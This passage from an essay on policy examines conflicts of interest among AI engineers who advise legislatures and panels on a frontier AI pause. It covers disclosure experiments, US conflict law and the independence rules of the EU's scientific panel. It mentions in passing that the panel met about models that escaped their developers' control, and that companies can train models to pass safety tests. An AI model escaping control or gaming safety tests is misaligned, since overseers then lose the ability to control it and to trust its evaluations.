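| **Disclosure** | Advisers declare their interests | Makes them visible | Makes it visible only if she mentions it |
| **Recusal** | Advisers withdraw from matters that affect their interests | Removes their influence on those matters | Would work if somebody knew about the wish |
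| **Divestment** | Advisers sell what they own | Removes the interest in shares | None |
| **Waiting periods** | Time must pass between a company job and an advisory one | Loosens ties to an employer | Delays her return without making her want it less |
| **Mixed panels** | Members have different interests | Helps if some members would gain from a restriction | Helps if some members have no such wish |
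| **Witnesses without a vote** | Interested experts give evidence and others decide | Limits their influence | Limits her influence, whatever her motive |

Divestment is the most thorough remedy for a financial interest, though an Anthropic engineer who agreed to sell all their holdings could need months to do it. It would not change anything for our engineer, who has already sold.

Barring an engineer from joining an AI company for a year after she leaves the panel would give her less reason to please a particular employer, but it wouldn't remove her interest in the advice she gives. She wants frontier work to exist when she returns, and a pause threatens that whether she has to wait a month or a year. Only a wait long enough to make her give up on returning would remove the interest, and few good engineers would join a panel on those terms.

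Taking away her vote is the only one of these rules that works without anyone finding out what she wants.

### The coin-jar experiment

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that almost every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Disclosure takes little effort, and nobody has to give anything up. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested whether it protects the people who receive the advice.

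Cain's doctoral thesis, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students and made each an adviser or an estimator. Advisers closely examined six jars of coins, one at a time, and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They wrote down a suggested value for each jar, and the experimenter passed the suggestion to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value.

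The jars held $18.16 on average, and estimators could earn up to $5 for an accurate guess. In one group, advisers were also paid for the estimator's accuracy. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the guess was above the true value, up to $5.50. In one of these two groups, the estimator also saw a note, in large type under the suggestion, about how the adviser was paid.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
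|---|---|---|---|
| **Adviser's suggestion** | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| **Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate** | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| **Estimator's guess** | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| **Gap between suggestion and guess** | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| **Average error of the guess** | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who saw the warning discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advice had risen by $4, so their errors were larger. They also earned less, and their advisers earned more, though these differences in pay narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

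Cain and colleagues suggested two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may exaggerate more to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers called moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

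The coin jars were not an ideal test, because participants tended to underestimate their value and exaggerated advice often pushed guesses towards the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses missed by more than they did without it.

Cain describes a second experiment, with 261 participants, that avoided this problem. Estimators estimated the prices of four houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Each kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers with an incentive to exaggerate suggested about $236,000 on average without disclosure and $255,000 with it. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they knew about the conflict. Discounting tended to bring them closer to the right price, but the advice they were correcting was also worse.

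People discount too little partly because they find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The warnings had no significant effect, and the answers still followed the suggestions.

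### When disclosure works

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that these experiments often made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying. Disclosure works less well when the bias is unintentional, which is probably the more common problem with engineers. An engineer can declare $5 million in shares and sincerely say that they don't affect her judgment. Her listeners may see that she is sincere and decide not to discount her advice.

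Knowing the adviser can make this worse. In research that Cain cites, many people accepted that doctors in general might respond to conflicts of interest, but few could imagine their own doctor doing so. A senator who has relied on the same engineer for years could easily feel the same way about that engineer.

Who makes the disclosure also matters. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosure can make people trust advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because they don't want to deny the adviser something she has just admitted wanting. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the interest. A legislature could therefore ask a clerk to announce each witness's interests. Legislators probably feel less of this pressure than patients do, especially at a public hearing where voters are watching.

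Competition between advisers may matter more than disclosure. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Engineers who testify to a legislature seldom face such competition. Many testify only once, and it may take years to find out whether they were right about a pause.

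Disclosure could also unfairly damage trust in good advisers. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, examine clients' trust in an adviser who gives up a bonus to give them good advice but must tell them the bonus exists. An engineer who supports a pause despite owning shares is in a similar position. Listeners who treat her disclosure only as a reason for suspicion will miss that her advice went against her interests.

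None of this is a good argument for secrecy. The experiments measured how one listener responded to one adviser, whereas a public declaration also lets journalists and opponents look into an engineer's interests. But legislators shouldn't assume that declaring a conflict resolves it.

### American law on government advisers

The main federal conflict-of-interest law for the executive branch is section 208 of the criminal code, which appears in the United States Code as *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It covers government employees, including outside experts who serve as "special" employees on advisory committees. They commit a crime if they participate personally and substantially, including by giving advice, in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *18 U.S.C. § 208* that there must be a close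 causal link between the matter and the interest.

The law also counts some other parties' financial interests as the employee's own, including those of her spouse, her minor children, any organisation that employs her, and anyone with whom she "is negotiating or has any arrangement concerning prospective employment".

Our engineer can advise on a pause as long as she only hopes to return. If she starts negotiating for a job with Anthropic, the company's financial interest counts as hers, and she would normally have to withdraw from matters that affect it. If her old company had promised to take her back, the law would apply from her first day on the panel.

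She could avoid the problem by waiting to answer recruiters until the panel had finished its report. Cain warns that disclosure rules can lead advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger them, even when this leaves them somewhat worse off, and people could avoid this law's conditions too. The law also covers only financial interests, so it would not apply if she were negotiating with a non-profit laboratory that had no financial stake in the decision, even if a pause would abolish the job.

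Congress lets officials grant exceptions. They may let an employee take part if her interest is too small to affect her work. For a member of an advisory committee, the official who appoints her may instead certify in writing that the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. Anyone can ask for a copy of the certificate.

The law does not cover members of Congress or the witnesses who testify to them. An OpenAI engineer with $10 million in shares would not break it by telling a Senate committee that a pause would be a disaster.

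### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems (Article 68, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu). The panel advises the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. A majority of the panel can also vote to alert the office to a dangerous model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) defines this independence fairly narrowly. A member may not work for a provider during her two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) also applied this rule to candidates when they applied. Neither document requires a waiting period, so our engineer could apply the day after leaving her company and rejoin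 it the day after leaving the panel.

The ban also applies to providers of any AI system, so it excludes someone who writes recruitment software at a small company, even though a halt to frontier training would barely affect her.

Applicants must also complete a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes if it appoints them. They must list relevant jobs from the past five years, research funding, intellectual property, and shares worth more than €10,000 in any one company. They must also say whether they have held a position in which they defended an opinion on the panel's subject, such as a job campaigning for an AI pause.

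Our engineer would declare her old job, but there is no specific question about where she hopes to work next. Applicants must report changes concerning "upcoming activities", which should cover a job she has accepted. The last question covers anything else that people could see as undermining her independence. Her hope of returning fits that description, but she would have to recognise it as a problem and volunteer it.

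Declaring an interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. The Commission can reject an applicant it considers to have a conflict of interest, or appoint her but exclude her from certain meetings, discussions or votes.

The European Commission has appointed 60 members. Most work at universities, and the rest work for public bodies, independent research organisations or civil society groups. In October 2026 they held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control and AI that improves itself. They may therefore have to advise on the work that our engineer hopes to resume.

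### The United Nations and Illinois

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. A similar duty would cover our engineer's wish for a job only if she, or whoever read her disclosure, thought it could be a conflict. Many experts would say it can't, as the long dispute about this in medicine shows.

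In Illinois, Senate Bill 315 deals with the independence of auditors who check AI companies. Independence usually means having no financial stake in the company being audited, but an auditor without one could still hope to work there. American accounting law has partly addressed this since 2002, when it began generally requiring an accounting firm to stop auditing a company that hires a member of the audit team as its finance chief within a year. A similar rule for AI would discourage companies from hiring their auditors, but it would not affect an auditor's wish for frontier development to continue.

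### Conflict statements in AI research

Advisory panels rely on published research, which discloses conflicts of interest inconsistently. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences on language processing, does not require a conflict-of-interest statement in its code of ethics. Many academic journals require one from the same researchers.

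Readers can see when an author works for a company, because papers list affiliations. Only about a tenth of the papers with a company author were written entirely by company staff, so most also had authors who looked independent from their affiliations. Readers can't see whether those authors own shares, do paid consulting or have been offered a job. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a simple disclosure statement or checkbox when authors submit a paper, which would reveal some of those ties, but probably not an academic's hope of joining a frontier company.

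Even where journals require researchers to declare their interests, they don't always do so properly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received funding or fellowships from the company. A search of a large research index found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged funding from Meta. Although these figures count different things, a thousand funded researchers would normally produce far more than 472 papers.

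Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found several papers whose authors reported company funding but declared no competing interests. They doubt that the authors meant to hide anything, and suggest that researchers often consider these ties irrelevant to their work. That would also explain how academics with AI companies could leave them out of an article on AI policy, as Casper and colleagues found. Researchers asked to list conflicts will leave out whatever they don't regard as one. It would be better to ask them for specific facts, such as who has paid them in the past five years.

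Even full disclosure doesn't show how an interest affected a study. Meta's staff, researching whether its platform improved well-being, accepted a result if chance alone would produce one that strong less than 10% of the time. A later study by Meta and academics found that people who left the platform before the 2020 election cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. After a statistical correction, chance alone would produce a result that strong 7.6% of the time. The researchers treated it as not significant, though it would have met the earlier standard. Stricter corrections are normal when a study tests many outcomes, so the choice was defensible, but no conflict statement would have alerted readers to the difference.

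Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors, reviewers and editors repeatedly about their ties, keep shared records of the answers and punish people who leave any out. They don't want to separate companies from universities completely, because academics need companies' data. Governments have a similar problem with engineers, because they need engineers' expertise.

### Would strict rules exclude the people who know most?

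If a government excluded everyone with an interest in frontier work from its panel, the panel might include nobody who had trained a frontier model. It could then miss practical problems that an engineer would spot, such as a safety test that companies can easily train their models to pass. It might also recommend a pause that companies could evade.

Whether excluding insiders is worthwhile depends on how much less outsiders know and how often insiders' interests determine their advice. In the earlier worked example, an impartial expert judged a restriction correctly 80% of the time, and half of the insiders opposed it whatever the evidence. If good and bad restrictions are equally common, these insiders vote correctly 65% of the time on average. An independent outsider who is right 70% of the time would be a better member, despite knowing less. But if only a fifth of insiders oppose restrictions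 whatever the evidence, insiders are right 74% of the time and the outsider would be a worse member. Insiders and the outsider are equally accurate when that share is a third.

Outsiders have a further advantage on a large panel, because their mistakes are more likely to cancel out. If half of the insiders vote according to their interests, only 40% of insiders support a good restriction, so a panel of 60 insiders would usually reject it. A panel of 60 outsiders would nearly always approve it if their errors were independent. These figures are invented, and outsiders can share a mistake too, but the example shows why a few insiders on a panel are much less of a problem than a majority of insiders.

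Governments can also recruit people who have recently left AI companies. The EU's panel includes Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, so its independence rule does not exclude everyone with inside experience. Former staff no longer have a salary to protect, though some still own shares or resent their former employer. Those who left most recently know the newest models best, but they may also be the most likely to want to return.

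Governments can also employ engineers directly. Those who test frontier models can learn a great deal about how the models behave without owning any part of the companies that make them. They learn less about training, unless the government trains large models itself. Public salaries are far below what frontier companies pay, so some engineers will treat a government post as a step towards a company job. American law would treat this as a conflict of interest only once they started negotiating for such a job.

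Insiders can also give evidence without taking part in the decision. If at least three members of the EU's panel ask, its chair may call a hearing where people from outside the panel testify. The Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company, so it doesn't have to rely on what witnesses choose to reveal.

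Witnesses can still strongly influence members who know less than they do, as Osterholm complained during the bird-flu dispute. A panel can reduce the problem by choosing its own witnesses instead of letting companies send them, and by having a nonvoting adviser with technical knowledge question them.

Our engineer could serve on the panel as well as testify. Applicants could state on a declaration form whether they would like to work on frontier AI in the next five years, and whether any proposal before the panel would stop that work. If she said yes to both, the Commission's existing rules would let it appoint her and make her abstain on those proposals. She could help the panel judge how dangerous a model was and leave the vote on a pause to others. Nobody could check her answers at the time, but if she said no and joined a frontier company six months later, the published form would be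 embarrassing.
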